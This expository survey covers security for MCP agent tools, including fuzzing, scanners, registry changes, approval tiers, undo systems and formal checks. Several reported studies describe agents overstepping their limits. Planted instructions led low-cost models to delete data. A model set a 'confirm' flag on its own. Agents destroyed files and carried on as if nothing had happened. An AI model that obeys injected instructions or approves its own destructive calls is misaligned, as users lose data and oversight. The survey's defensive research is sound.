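AgentRaft's tests show what data whole agents pass on. Running a single tool is simpler and can settle questions that reading the code leaves open. For example, *FlowGuard* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions strings that look like passwords. A code checker may report such a string as a leak even though it is only a placeholder. A tester can confirm that the leak is real by calling the tool and getting back a working password.

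A running tool includes libraries and settings as well as the developer's own code. Servers on the internet may also differ from their published code. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of internet servers, lists version differences, wrapper programs and the operator's settings among the reasons.

Tests can also miss code that runs only on a certain date or for a certain customer. And if a tool runs on someone else's computer, the tester sees only its responses. A remote calendar server could return the right events for `list_events` while its operator sells them to an advertiser, and the tester couldn't tell from the responses.

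### Where the 253 flaws came from

In October 2026, Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, reported on flaws in 118 MCP servers. The number comes from *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026), which presents a program of the same name. ToFu is a fuzzer, a program that runs other software again and again with generated inputs. Most fuzzers look for crashes, but a tool that reads a file outside its allowed folder may return normally. ToFu therefore works out what each tool should refuse:

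1. A language model reads the tool's description and input format and picks suitable checks from a collection of 74. If an input is supposed to be a file in the user's workspace, one check is that the tool opens no file outside it.
2. The model adapts some hostile inputs to the tool's format.
3. The fuzzer varies these inputs for 60 seconds, favouring those that reach new parts of the code.
4. If the tool is in Python, ToFu records which files it opens, which programs it starts and which connections it makes. For other tools, it mostly has to go by whether the tool accepted an input it should have refused.
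5. Ordinary code, not the language model, decides whether the tool failed a check.

In one run, ToFu reported 169 suspected flaws in Python servers when it used the records in step 4, but only 107 when it ignored them. A tester of a remote server never has these records.

ToFu reported 508 suspected flaws in all. Ananto and colleagues reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253:

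| Flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| The tool repeats hostile text in its output without neutralising it | 115 |
| An input can reach files outside the allowed folder | 64 |
| An input can forge lines in a log | 58 |
| The tool contacts addresses it should refuse | 7 |
| The tool sends out data it should keep | 5 |
| An input can run system commands | 3 |
| The tool leaves a temporary file behind | 1 |

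Repeated text and forged log lines make up 68% of the total. They can do harm, for instance if an application displays the output as a web page, but the 64 file flaws endanger private data more directly.

The 118 servers with a flaw are 43% of the 273 that ToFu could test properly, not of all servers. The researchers started with 1,404 code repositories that offered at least one tool, but many of the servers would not start, or needed a login or a database that the test machine did not have. On a server for Google's office software, only one tool worked, because the machine had no Google account. The calendar agent's tools would have had the same problem, so large tests of this kind probably leave out many of the tools that handle private data.

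Even for the tools ToFu can run, finding no flaws in a minute of fuzzing is modest evidence that a tool has none. Of the 253 flaws, 22 appeared only in longer runs, one of them after 70 minutes. When the researchers repeated the one-minute test three times, each run produced about 430 suspected flaws, but only 342 appeared in all three. ToFu also tests one call at a time, so it would not find flaws that arise only from a chain of tool calls.

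Testing can also be dangerous. One server deleted files outside its workspace on the researchers' machine, and another closed terminal sessions that did not belong to it, so the researchers ran the fuzzer in a sandbox.

### Scanner alerts and a list of 20 tools

In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) tested existing scanners. They used AI agents to turn public code into running servers, repairing each one until it answered real MCP requests. The resulting collection, MCPZoo, contains 64,611 distinct servers, of which more than 37,288 can run. The scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Different scanners' results also often conflicted.

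Suppose a company wants to approve 20 tools, each from a different and fairly typical server. It should expect the scanners to flag about 19 of the servers, and there is a 53% chance that they flag all 20. A flag this common carries almost no information:

P(flaw | flag) = P(flaw and flag) / P(flag) ≤ P(flaw) / 0.9689 ≈ 1.03 × P(flaw).

If one server in ten has a serious flaw, the probability that a particular server has one rises from 10% to at most 10.3% when the scanners flag it.

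The individual alerts are more useful because a reviewer can use them to decide where to look. With one alert per tool, at least 10 of the 20 would probably be false, and the reviewer would have to investigate all 20 to find out which ones. Even if half of the alerts are false, fewer than half of the tools may be safe. If each tool had three alerts and 30 of the 60 were true, anywhere from 10 to 20 tools could be flawed.

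Some types of scanner alert are more reliable than others. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, checked 294 findings from a pattern-based scanner and judged 56% of them true. That share was 93% for alerts about software libraries not pinned to a specific version and 17% for alerts about command injection. It would be reasonable to act on the library alerts directly, but to trace the data before acting on a command injection alert.

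Scanners also miss real attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that the scanner mcp-scan detected four of 120 deliberately malicious servers. Hou and colleagues instead used publicly reported flaws to compare MCP-BiFlow with four other checkers.

Human reviewers still need to check the flaws that language models report. *Hunt Them All*, a study by the security vendor Trend Micro, covers about 19,000 repositories. One AI agent reported 17,558 flaws, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. Another agent examined a random sample of 2,287 of the remaining flaws and kept 438. Human reviewers confirmed that 93 of those were exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample.

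TrendAI multiplies this 4.1% by 19,000 repositories to estimate about 770 exploitable flaws. But the 4.1% is a share of suspected flaws, not of repositories. 4.1% of the 15,000 suspected flaws is about 610, and these would be in fewer than 610 repositories because some contain several. The true number may be higher, since nobody checked the 1,849 candidates that the last agent discarded. The study also excluded missing authentication, which other surveys count.

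### How often servers change

A tool can change after it has passed every check. Kraishan examined the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, in August 2026. Of its 21,643 servers, 8,900 had more than one published version, and 51.1% of these had changed their description, software packages or web address between versions. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

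Of the servers with several versions, 40.6% had at least one "silent" change, in which the identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes are probably harmless, since even a reworded description counts. The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

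Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found much less change. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed, and about three quarters never changed. The two studies' results are closer than these figures suggest, because Kraishan's 51.1% excludes servers with only one version. The servers that changed in Kraishan's study made up 21% of the whole registry.

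Neither study measures how often tools change their behaviour. The registry stores neither tool definitions nor the code behind them, so a server can replace a handler while its registry entry stays the same.

It is better to recheck a server whenever its entry changes, and the whole registry from time to time, than to recheck only the servers that have changed most in the past. Bharti found that rechecking the 5% that had changed most would have caught only about a fifth of the later description changes among known servers, and none among new arrivals.

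### What signatures, pins and fingerprints prove

A host can detect many changes by comparing a tool with the approved version. The usual method is a fingerprint, or hash, a short value computed from data that almost certainly changes if the data does. Let D₀ be the names, descriptions and input formats of the approved tools, and D those that the server offers today. The host stores H(D₀) at approval and later checks whether

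H(D) = H(D₀).

If a server's current fingerprint differs from the one recorded at approval, the host can block the server until somebody has reviewed the change. Hosts can fingerprint a downloaded package in the same way. A simpler measure is a version pin, which is an instruction to install only a particular version. Developers can also sign a release digitally with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

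| Check | What a pass proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a release | the holder of a certain key signed exactly this code | the code may be harmful, or a thief may have the key |
| Version pin | the installed package has the approved version number | the libraries it loads may have changed |
| Fingerprint of a package | its files are the approved ones | a remote service it calls may have changed |
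| Fingerprint of tool definitions | the model sees the same names, descriptions and input formats | the code behind them may have changed |

None of these checks can make an unsafe tool safe. In an experiment by Aun and colleagues, a signed and pinned tool disclosed data in 9 of 15 runs. A pin would have protected users who had installed postmark-mcp before its malicious update, but it would also have kept users of the MCP project's git server on a version with known flaws, so somebody has to review new versions and move the pin.

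Changes are hardest to detect on remote servers because the user has no package to pin. The host can store the server's address and a fingerprint of its tool definitions, but the operator can change a tool's code without altering either.

### Attested admission

A host also has to decide which servers it may use at all. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a system that does this for Enclawed, an agent product made by Metere's company. A server publishes a short signed statement of its identity and the most sensitive level of data it may handle. Before the first tool call, the host downloads this statement and admits the server only if

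- a key on the host's own list signed the statement and has not expired,
- the host allows that key to vouch for the claimed level,
- the level is at least as high as the task requires, and
- the server's address is among those in the statement, if it lists any.

The host keeps a separate list of permitted tools for each server, so admitting a server does not admit all of its tools. It records every decision in a log that is hard to alter unnoticed. For Google's Gmail server, the list includes tools for searching messages and creating drafts. If a prompt injection leads the model to request a tool called `delete_everything`, the host refuses before contacting Google, even if the server offers it. Google does not publish a signed statement of this kind, so the protection comes from the tool list and from Enclawed's deliberate decision to connect.

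Metere's system refused every forged statement and every forbidden tool in its maker's own tests. The tests did not cover what a server does once admitted, and Metere says a malicious server can still misbehave within its permitted tools. The statement contains a version number but no fingerprint of the code, so an operator could replace a handler and keep the same statement. Signers cannot yet revoke an individual statement. By default, the free edition only warns about failed checks, which keeps it compatible with existing setups but leaves users to decide how to respond.

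### Recognising a tool by its behaviour

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect a changed handler without seeing its code. When somebody approves a tool, the program ProbeID sends the tool up to 512 test inputs, called probes, and stores the responses. Later it resends a random selection of the probes, removes details that always change, such as timestamps, and compares the new responses with the old.

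Write f₀(x) for the stored response to input x, f(x) for the new one, and d for the difference between them on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference over m probes is

Δ = (1/m) Σ d(f(xᵢ), f₀(xᵢ)).

ProbeID refuses the tool if Δ exceeds a set limit. In the strictest version, d is 0 for identical responses and 1 for any others, and a single mismatch is enough for refusal. If a changed tool answers differently on a share φ of inputs, the chance that m random probes all miss the change is then

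(1 − φ)ᵐ.

A change that affects one input in twenty goes undetected 19% of the time with 32 probes and just under 5% of the time with 59. ProbeID's original limits allow for some random variation, which makes small changes harder to catch. In one test of 22 tools using those limits, replacements that altered one answer in twenty went undetected for 14 of the tools.

The researchers also altered ten tools that an agent used. For eight of them, exact comparison accepted the altered version in 15% of checks with 8 probes, in 0.6% with 32 and never with 64 or more. The other two always passed, because none of the stored probes triggered the change. One of these tools needed data created by earlier calls, and the probes had never created any.

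The altered tools gave the agent wrong values in 15 of 16 tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it. The two tools that the probes could not catch caused all the remaining errors. The agent completed every task in both conditions, so a developer who measured only task success would not have noticed the wrong values.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues then checked 59 real tools for eleven weeks. Seven changed their responses even though the researchers had pinned the servers' versions. Three were weather tools with new content, and one recommended pages from Amazon's documentation. The other three changed when the researchers reinstalled the same versions, because a software kit the tools relied on accepted a range of versions of another library. None of these changes suggests an attack, but a strict check would have stopped all seven tools until somebody approved the new responses.

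ProbeID is better suited to detecting falsified data than leaks. If `send_email` began to copy every message to a stranger but still returned "sent", its responses would match the stored ones. Testing `send_email` would also mean sending up to 512 emails, so probes are restricted to tools that only read data or that run in a sandbox. ProbeID also can't detect that a tool was already malicious at approval, because it only checks whether the tool's responses have changed since then.

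### When a server adds a tool later

To keep a tool set fixed, the host must reject new tools or at least ask the user about them. Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, examined four popular hosts: Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. These hosts loaded a server's current tools after a restart, a configuration change or re-enabling of the server, depending on the host. They stored the new descriptions without validating them. Metere reports that a typical host shows the model every tool a server advertises, including those the server adds after admission.

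A calendar server could therefore add a tool called `share_calendar` overnight, and the model might call it the next morning. By default, hosts asked the user to confirm each call, so an attentive user might notice the new tool. But in the broadest automatic mode that Li and Gao found, every tool from every connected server ran without confirmation. A narrower mode skipped confirmation only for tools the user had chosen, which is much safer when servers can add tools. The hosts may have changed since 2025, so a developer should test how a host handles new tools by adding a harmless one to a server and restarting the host.

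The new tool may also have the same name as an approved one. When two servers offered tools with the same name, the hosts sometimes called the wrong server's tool. A list of approved tools should therefore record which server each tool belongs to, as Metere's does.

### What a registry listing is worth

Li and Gao studied six registries with 67,057 servers and found no process for vetting submitted tools before listing them. Several registries only link to code stored elsewhere, usually on GitHub. If a developer gives up the account behind a link, a stranger may be able to register the old name and put different code under it. Li and Gao found 304 servers that somebody could take over through a redirected account.

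According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the security company Ox Security submitted a harmless test package to 11 registries, and nine accepted it without a security review.

Anyone can publish a server in the official MCP registry. Kraishan found that about 15% of the entries with a usable GitHub link pointed to code that was no longer there. Entries do not contain tool definitions, so they do not show which tools a server had when it was listed. Popularity is a poor substitute for a review, since a server's number of GitHub stars was practically unrelated to the number of problems the scanner found.

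A listing in such a registry helps people find a server but is hardly evidence that its tools are safe. A listing in a directory that reviews its entries could be stronger evidence, depending on which version the reviewers examined, whether they ran the tools or only read the descriptions, and whether they review the server again when it changes.

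## Tools that delete or overwrite data, and who must approve a call

A tool that has passed every check can still destroy data, for example when the calendar agent's model calls `update_event` on the wrong meeting. A taint checker would not flag this call, since the model's input is supposed to reach the calendar. Whether the call is right depends on what the user wanted, so somebody has to check the call itself or make sure it can be undone.

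*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory, because the system reads "~" as shorthand for that directory. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The harm was permanent in 40% of the cases where the outcome is known, though people are probably more likely to report a permanent loss than one they quickly fixed.

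### Annotations from the server

An MCP server can attach annotations to a tool, which tell the host what kind of effects to expect. A blog post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes four of them:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value if the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may destroy data rather than only add to it | true |
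| `idempotentHint` | repeating the same call is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with outside systems or people | true |

The default values describe the worst case, so a host should treat a tool without annotations as destructive. With accurate annotations, a host could run `list_events` without asking the user, and ask only before running `update_event`.

A malicious server could mark a deleting tool as read-only, and a host that relied on that annotation would run the tool without asking for approval. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires hosts to distrust annotations unless they come from trusted servers. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the design how a host could use an annotation it cannot trust. One answer is that a host only needs to trust annotations that would let it skip approval. If a server marks its own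 tool as destructive, the host can safely act on that annotation, because the worst result is an unnecessary approval request.

### How a server asks the user

A server can also ask the user itself, through a mechanism called elicitation. For a tool that deletes calendar events, it would work like this:

1. The host forwards the model's call to the server.
2. The server deletes nothing yet and returns a question, such as whether to delete the meeting with Bob.
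3. The host shows the user the question and which server is asking. The user can accept, decline or dismiss it.
4. The host repeats the call with the answer attached, and the server deletes the event only if the user accepted.

The user answers through the host, so the model cannot answer for them. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) prohibits a server from using such a form to request a password or access token. The server must instead send the user to a web page, which keeps the secret from the host and the model.

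Elicitation works only if the host supports it. *Elicitation* requires servers to handle cases where the host fails to relay the question, but *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the specification does not settle whether the server should then proceed or refuse. Developers have made different choices. The confirmation rules of one server for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, let calls proceed by default. A server for the mapping program QGIS normally skips its own confirmation because its developer expects hosts to ask.

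### Most servers leave the question to others

Yao and colleagues studied both servers and hosts in November 2026. They count a tool as destructive if it can send messages, transfer money, run any command it is given, or erase or replace data for good. They sorted such tools into five tiers:

| Tier | What happens before the tool acts | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | no confirmation and no destructive annotation | 70% |
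| T1 | the server marks the tool as destructive but does not ask | 20% |
| T2 | the server accepts a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| T3 | the server asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise proceeds | 0.2% |
| T4 | the server refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The estimates come from 1,000 code repositories in the official MCP registry, made up of the 200 with the most stars and 800 drawn at random from the rest. A program found 16,711 tools in them and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. Two language models independently read the code of 366 flagged tools, and a third settled their disagreements, which left 269 destructive tools. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools and gave 58 of them the same tier as the models had.

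In 40 repositories where the researchers listed every tool, the flagging program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, since the interval for T0 is 43% to 88%.

A typical T2 tool has an input called `confirm`, which the model must set to true. This might make the model reconsider, but it doesn't involve a person. One model tested set `confirm` to true on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it.

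Even servers that use elicitation often do not require the user's answer. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default request the user's confirmation before a destructive action. If the host cannot relay the request, 38 of them block the action, 30 go ahead, and 100 accept a confirmation from the model instead.

### Hosts decide most outcomes

The researchers also traced what happens to an ordinary tool call in 41 popular open-source hosts, made up of 25 applications and 16 development kits (libraries for building agents). By default, 32 of the 41 had no approval step, including 16 of the applications and all 16 kits. Seven applications, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, asked the user before ordinary calls. Codex CLI decided from the annotations, and Qwen Code let a language model decide.

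The makers of development kits leave approval to the developers who use them, and 12 of the 16 kits offer some way to add it. This is reasonable if the developers know that approval is left to them. But if a developer assumes that the server will request approval, and the server's author assumed that the host would, the agent deletes data without approval.

To measure how often this happens, Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications, weighting the tools to represent all those flagged. No approval step exists in 64% of the applications. In about 95% of the pairs with these applications, the server neither asks nor refuses, so the share of pairs without enforced approval is roughly

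0.64 × 0.95 ≈ 0.61.

The exact figure is 60.7%, but it depends heavily on which applications are counted. Including the development kits raises it to 74.9%. Adding seven closed-source products instead, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowers it from 60.7% to 47.5%, judging by their documentation. Every application counts equally, however many users it has, so 60.7% is not the share of real deletions that nobody approves.

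Yao and colleagues then tested agents on a harmless server that deletes notes from a temporary list. They planted an instruction to delete a note that the user had not mentioned. Across four development kits, four of the five low-cost models carried out the injected deletion in 479 of their 960 combined runs, and the fifth never did in its 240 runs. These counts do not measure how frontier models would behave. The software around the models gave little protection. When the server only annotated its tool as destructive, all 180 deletions that the models attempted succeeded.

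### What more prompts would achieve

Yao and colleagues calculated how other defaults would change the results. For the 25 applications, the shares of pairs would be:

| Default | Destructive tool runs without enforced approval | Server refuses | User is asked about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
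| Every host asks unless the tool's annotations call it safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions to the user would change little because so few servers ask any. Requiring every server to get an answer before a destructive call would block most such calls, including many that the user had just approved in the host, because the server cannot detect that approval. The researchers suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain the user's approval.

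Having hosts ask for approval unless a tool is annotated as safe looks much better. The remaining 5.4% comes from destructive tools wrongly annotated as read-only or non-destructive. The true figure is probably higher, since including the tools that the program had not flagged raises it to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

The drawback is that users would be asked about 82.6% of harmless tools instead of 32.5%. That figure covers only harmless tools that the program had flagged as possibly destructive, and users would be asked about others too. For example, if a calendar server did not annotate `list_events`, the user would be asked every time the agent read the calendar.

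### Whether people read the prompts

Asking people to approve more calls helps only if they think about each answer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research in which few users paid attention to permission screens when installing apps, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked familiar. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking more often can be less safe, because a reviewer who has approved 300 routine actions is likely to approve a malicious one.

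*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 people whose approval was required for every action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Twelve of them (35%) let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

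Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, 30 of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. People may also have been less careful than usual because no real files were at stake.

Another group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, so fewer prompts evidently did not make them more careful. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter. All later recruits went into the group with rules, so assignment to the groups was not fully random.

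A rough calculation shows how bad fatigue would have to be to cancel the benefit of asking. Suppose users approve a fraction a of the unwanted destructive calls they are asked about. If all pairs of tool and application were equally common, the share of unwanted calls that go ahead would be about

0.607 + 0.348a under current defaults, and

0.054 + 0.94a if hosts asked unless a tool was annotated as safe.

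With a = 35%, as for the timesheet, these are 73% and 38%. The extra prompts would have to raise a to about 72% to cancel the gain. That seems high for people who read the prompts, but it is not far above the 67% in Yan's group with rules. Asking by default is therefore probably an improvement, provided developers annotate harmless tools so that users don't get too many prompts.

Better approval prompts would also help. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the prompt did not tell the user enough to decide. In one, Codex asked the user to approve a multi-part script just to replace a single word in a file. A prompt that showed the word before and after would be much easier to judge. Better wording could not fix the problem in 80 reports, including a few of the 31, because users had approved actions automatically.

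### Previews, undo and limits on damage

A server can avoid some mistakes by returning a preview, such as a list of the records it would delete, but a person has to see it. If the model can read the preview and confirm the deletion itself, the tool is still in tier T2.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed letting agents act first and having people check the results, arguing that a result is often easier to judge than the code that would produce it. Their system, GoEx, makes actions reversible where possible, for example by saving a copy of an email before deleting it. Where an action can't be undone, GoEx limits the possible damage in advance, for example by letting the agent read emails but not send them.

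Later systems extend this to longer tasks. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. It also describes STRATUS, in which a separate undo agent records the actions it may have to reverse. Such features are still rare in research on long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works.

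Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. If a program that should only check code for errors also deletes two source files, the agent sees the deletions and can return to the previous snapshot.

YoloFS was tested with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job, but the user could still reject the changes. In one of these, a script for publishing a program also deleted the source code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. On 112 ordinary tasks, YoloFS reduced the number of questions per task from 0.9 to 0.4, with about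 the same success rate.

The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. In a large project, a missing file could be one of hundreds of changes, and a user who clicks through prompts may also accept the final list without reading it. Still, one review of actual changes takes less attention than many prompts about commands that haven't run yet.

Undo does not help with leaks. If the calendar agent moves the wrong meeting, it can move it back, but it cannot take back an email that Bob has already read. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) likewise does not count restoring a local copy as undoing a disclosure. YoloFS therefore asks for approval before an agent reads sensitive files.

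Restoring an earlier state can cause new harm. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent may repeat external actions after a restoration unless the system has recorded which ones already took effect. For example, it might pay the same bill twice.

### Rules enforced inside a database

An agent can also corrupt a database by adding false records that look genuine. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, gave an example in June 2026. A tax agent reads a table of receipts and fills a table of business expenses, recording what percentage of each purchase was for business. Under US tax law, only half the cost of a meal is deductible, but the agent enters more than 50%.

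Ordinary database protections do not prevent this. The agent needs to read every receipt, so blocking access would stop it from working. A simple check on the expenses table cannot help either, because only the receipts table records which purchases were meals.

The group's system, Data Flow Control, lets the database's owner set rules for how new data may be derived from old:

| Requirement | Rule | If the rule is broken |
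|---|---|---|
| Lawful | an expense derived from a meal receipt may be at most 50% business use | leave out the row |
| Grounded | every expense must come from a receipt with the same ID | cancel the query |
| Private | released results must combine several users' receipts, unless an administrator runs the query | leave out the row |

Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, defines the rules precisely. Let o be a row that a query would produce, M(o) the source records that contributed to it, and B the rule's condition. In the basic case, the database keeps o only if

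B(M(o)) is true.

The rule for grounded expenses is therefore stricter than a comparison of values. The database rejects an expense that the agent typed in, even if it matches a real receipt, because no receipt contributed to the row.

Recording the origin of every row can make a query thousands of times slower. Summers avoids this by rewriting the query so that the database checks the condition while computing the result. For the privacy rule, a query that adds up receipts would also count how many users they came from, and the database would drop any total based on only one user. Across five database systems, the average overhead was close to zero. In DAPLab's example, a query that took 100 milliseconds took 100.11 milliseconds with a rule.

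DAPLab also tested whether language models could do the checking instead. It gave two frontier models the meal rule, a query and its results, and asked whether the query broke the rule. In each setting, five queries complied and five did not. The best accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, and GPT-5.5 reached it by rejecting every query.

Ten queries per setting is a small test, and newer models may do better. In another experiment, Summers had GPT-5.2 check 1,000 updates against a simpler rule, a list of permitted status changes. It made no mistakes but took about a hundred times as long as the database rule. A database rule also gives the same answer every time, so it is a better final safeguard wherever someone can state the requirement exactly.

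The rules in *Data Flow Control* apply to one query at a time. If an agent copied receipts into a temporary table and then filled the expenses table from there, the meal rule would not apply to the second query. *Environment Steering* (2026) extends the rules to data passed between an agent's actions and tells the agent which rule it broke so that it can try again.

The rules also depend on correct data. If a receipt lists a dinner as office supplies, the agent can deduct the full amount. The rules don't cover deletions, because they apply to rows that a query returns, adds or changes. An agent that must never delete records can use a database account without permission to delete. If deleting is part of its job, the owner needs a backup that the agent cannot access.

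## Models, contracts and type systems that prove properties in advance

DAPLab's database rules check each query as it runs. A proof can establish before the agent starts that no run will break a rule, including runs on inputs that nobody has tried. It needs three things:

- a specification, which states exactly what must or must not happen,
- a program, or a simplified model of one, and
- a checker, which is software that searches for violations or verifies each step of the argument.

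Suppose the specification is that `send_email` delivers a message only to the address in the call. A proof could be about the tool's code, a model of the tool or the code that calls it:

| Subject of the proof | What it could establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The handler's code | the handler sends the message to nobody else | flaws in the libraries and mail service it relies on |
| A model of the tool | a simplified `send_email` reaches only one recipient | whether the real handler behaves like the model |
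| The code that calls the tool | the agent passes on only approved addresses | what the handler does with the message |

Nobody could have proved that postmark-mcp's code met this specification after its developer added the hidden copy. A proof about a formal model or the calling code would still have succeeded, and most published work on agents concerns these two.

### The calendar agent in Alloy

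Doshi and colleagues modelled the calendar agent and searched the model for leaks. They began with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that engineers use to find hazards in aircraft and self-driving cars. For the calendar agent, it works as follows:

1. List the people affected, here the user and the other people attending an event.
2. List what they value and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy and could lose it through a leak. Attendees value timely news and could hear about a change too late.
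3. Find behaviour that would cause a loss, such as putting private details in an email.
4. Decide which losses are serious enough to address, and write requirements for them.

This produced the privacy requirement behind the flow rule for `send_email`, and a requirement that the agent promptly tell all other attendees whenever it changes an event. The second requirement became a rule about order, under which the agent must send one email to every attendee right after each call to `update_event`.

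These rules can conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks `send_email` once the agent has called `list_events`. But the agent has to list events to find scheduling conflicts, so under this policy it could never announce its changes by email.

The model uses Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. It includes the agent's steps, tools and messages, with labels for secrecy and trustworthiness. A condition called `private_leak` is true if private data reaches a tool that is not allowed to receive it. The Alloy Analyzer searches every possible run up to a chosen size.

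The Analyzer quickly found violations without the rules, including private data in an email to an outsider, but found none once the rules were added. It still found useful runs under the rules, such as one in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants without leaking anything. This showed that the rules did not prevent leaks by blocking all email.

A bounded search can miss leaks that take more steps than the bound allows. The customer service agent that saves private details in a note and later publishes them needs four calls, so a search limited to three would miss the leak. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) therefore uses searches of up to 12 operations only to find counterexamples. It argues that small models are still useful because recent incidents depended on a single tool or endpoint. A bound is not always necessary.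 According to *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), a checker can always decide whether data stays confined if the model has finitely many trust domains and security levels.

### The gap between model and code

Alloy checks a model of `send_email`, not its code. The model represents the tool as a set of labels and conditions: it takes an address, a title and content, and must not receive unrelated private data. If the real handler also copied each message to an analytics service, the model would not change and the Analyzer would still find no leak.

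Doshi and colleagues want each MCP server to label its tools, declaring what they can do, whether their data is confidential and whether their output is trustworthy. A company can probably rely on such labels for tools it wrote itself. For other tools, Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring certification, and they hope it will eventually be possible to check some labels against the code.

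The Alloy result therefore shows that no run within the bound leaks data, provided that the tools behave as their labels state and something enforces the rules. The program that would intercept real tool calls and enforce the rules was still planned when the paper appeared.

Two other projects connect models more closely to working software. *AgentRFC* (2026) takes runs that break a rule in a model and replays them against a live implementation to check whether the flaw is real. It cannot reveal a flaw that is missing from the model, because there is no run to replay. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts the model automatically from the code that defines an agent's workflow. For an email-sorting workflow with eight steps, this saves the developer from writing about 60 lines by hand. The resulting graph shows the order of the steps, but it would not show a hidden copy of the data made inside a handler.

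### Conditions before and after a call

A contract states what must be true before a call and what must be true after it. The usual notation is

{P} t {Q},

which means that if condition P holds before tool t runs, condition Q holds afterwards. A developer can try to prove this from the tool's code or have software check both conditions at each call. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, chose to check them at each call.

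ToolGate keeps a record S of facts it has accepted. It runs a tool only if S satisfies the tool's precondition P. When the tool returns a result r, ToolGate adds r to S only if S and r together satisfy the tool's postcondition Q. Otherwise it discards r and tries another tool.

In one example, a user asks about today's weather in New York. The contract requires the temperature, the humidity and a description of the conditions. One tool returns 72 degrees and sunny but no humidity, so ToolGate discards the answer. Another returns the same temperature and conditions, plus a humidity of 65%, and ToolGate accepts it. The rejected answer would have been good enough for most users, so the contract was stricter than the task required.

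ToolGate made agents considerably more successful. These are the average success rates of GPT-5.2 on tasks in navigation, software repositories and finance:

| Checks used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Both | 57.0% |
| Only after the call | 52.5% |
| Only before the call | 46.2% |
| Neither | 37.6% |

ToolGate rejected 29.4% of calls on these tasks. It stopped 17.6% before the tool ran, often because the model had invented a value such as a file's ID. It rejected the other 11.8% afterwards, mostly because the tool had returned an empty result.

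These results show that contracts catch mistakes, but not that the tools are safe. In the paper's formal argument, running a tool is a function Exec(t, S) = r that returns some result, and the argument does not cover the tool's code. Only the check before the call can prevent a harmful deletion or email, because discarding the result afterwards does not undo what the tool did.

The guarantee also requires correct contracts. The contract for a tool that lists files requires the result to match ToolGate's own record of the file system. If another program has added a file since the record was last updated, a correct list would fail the check.

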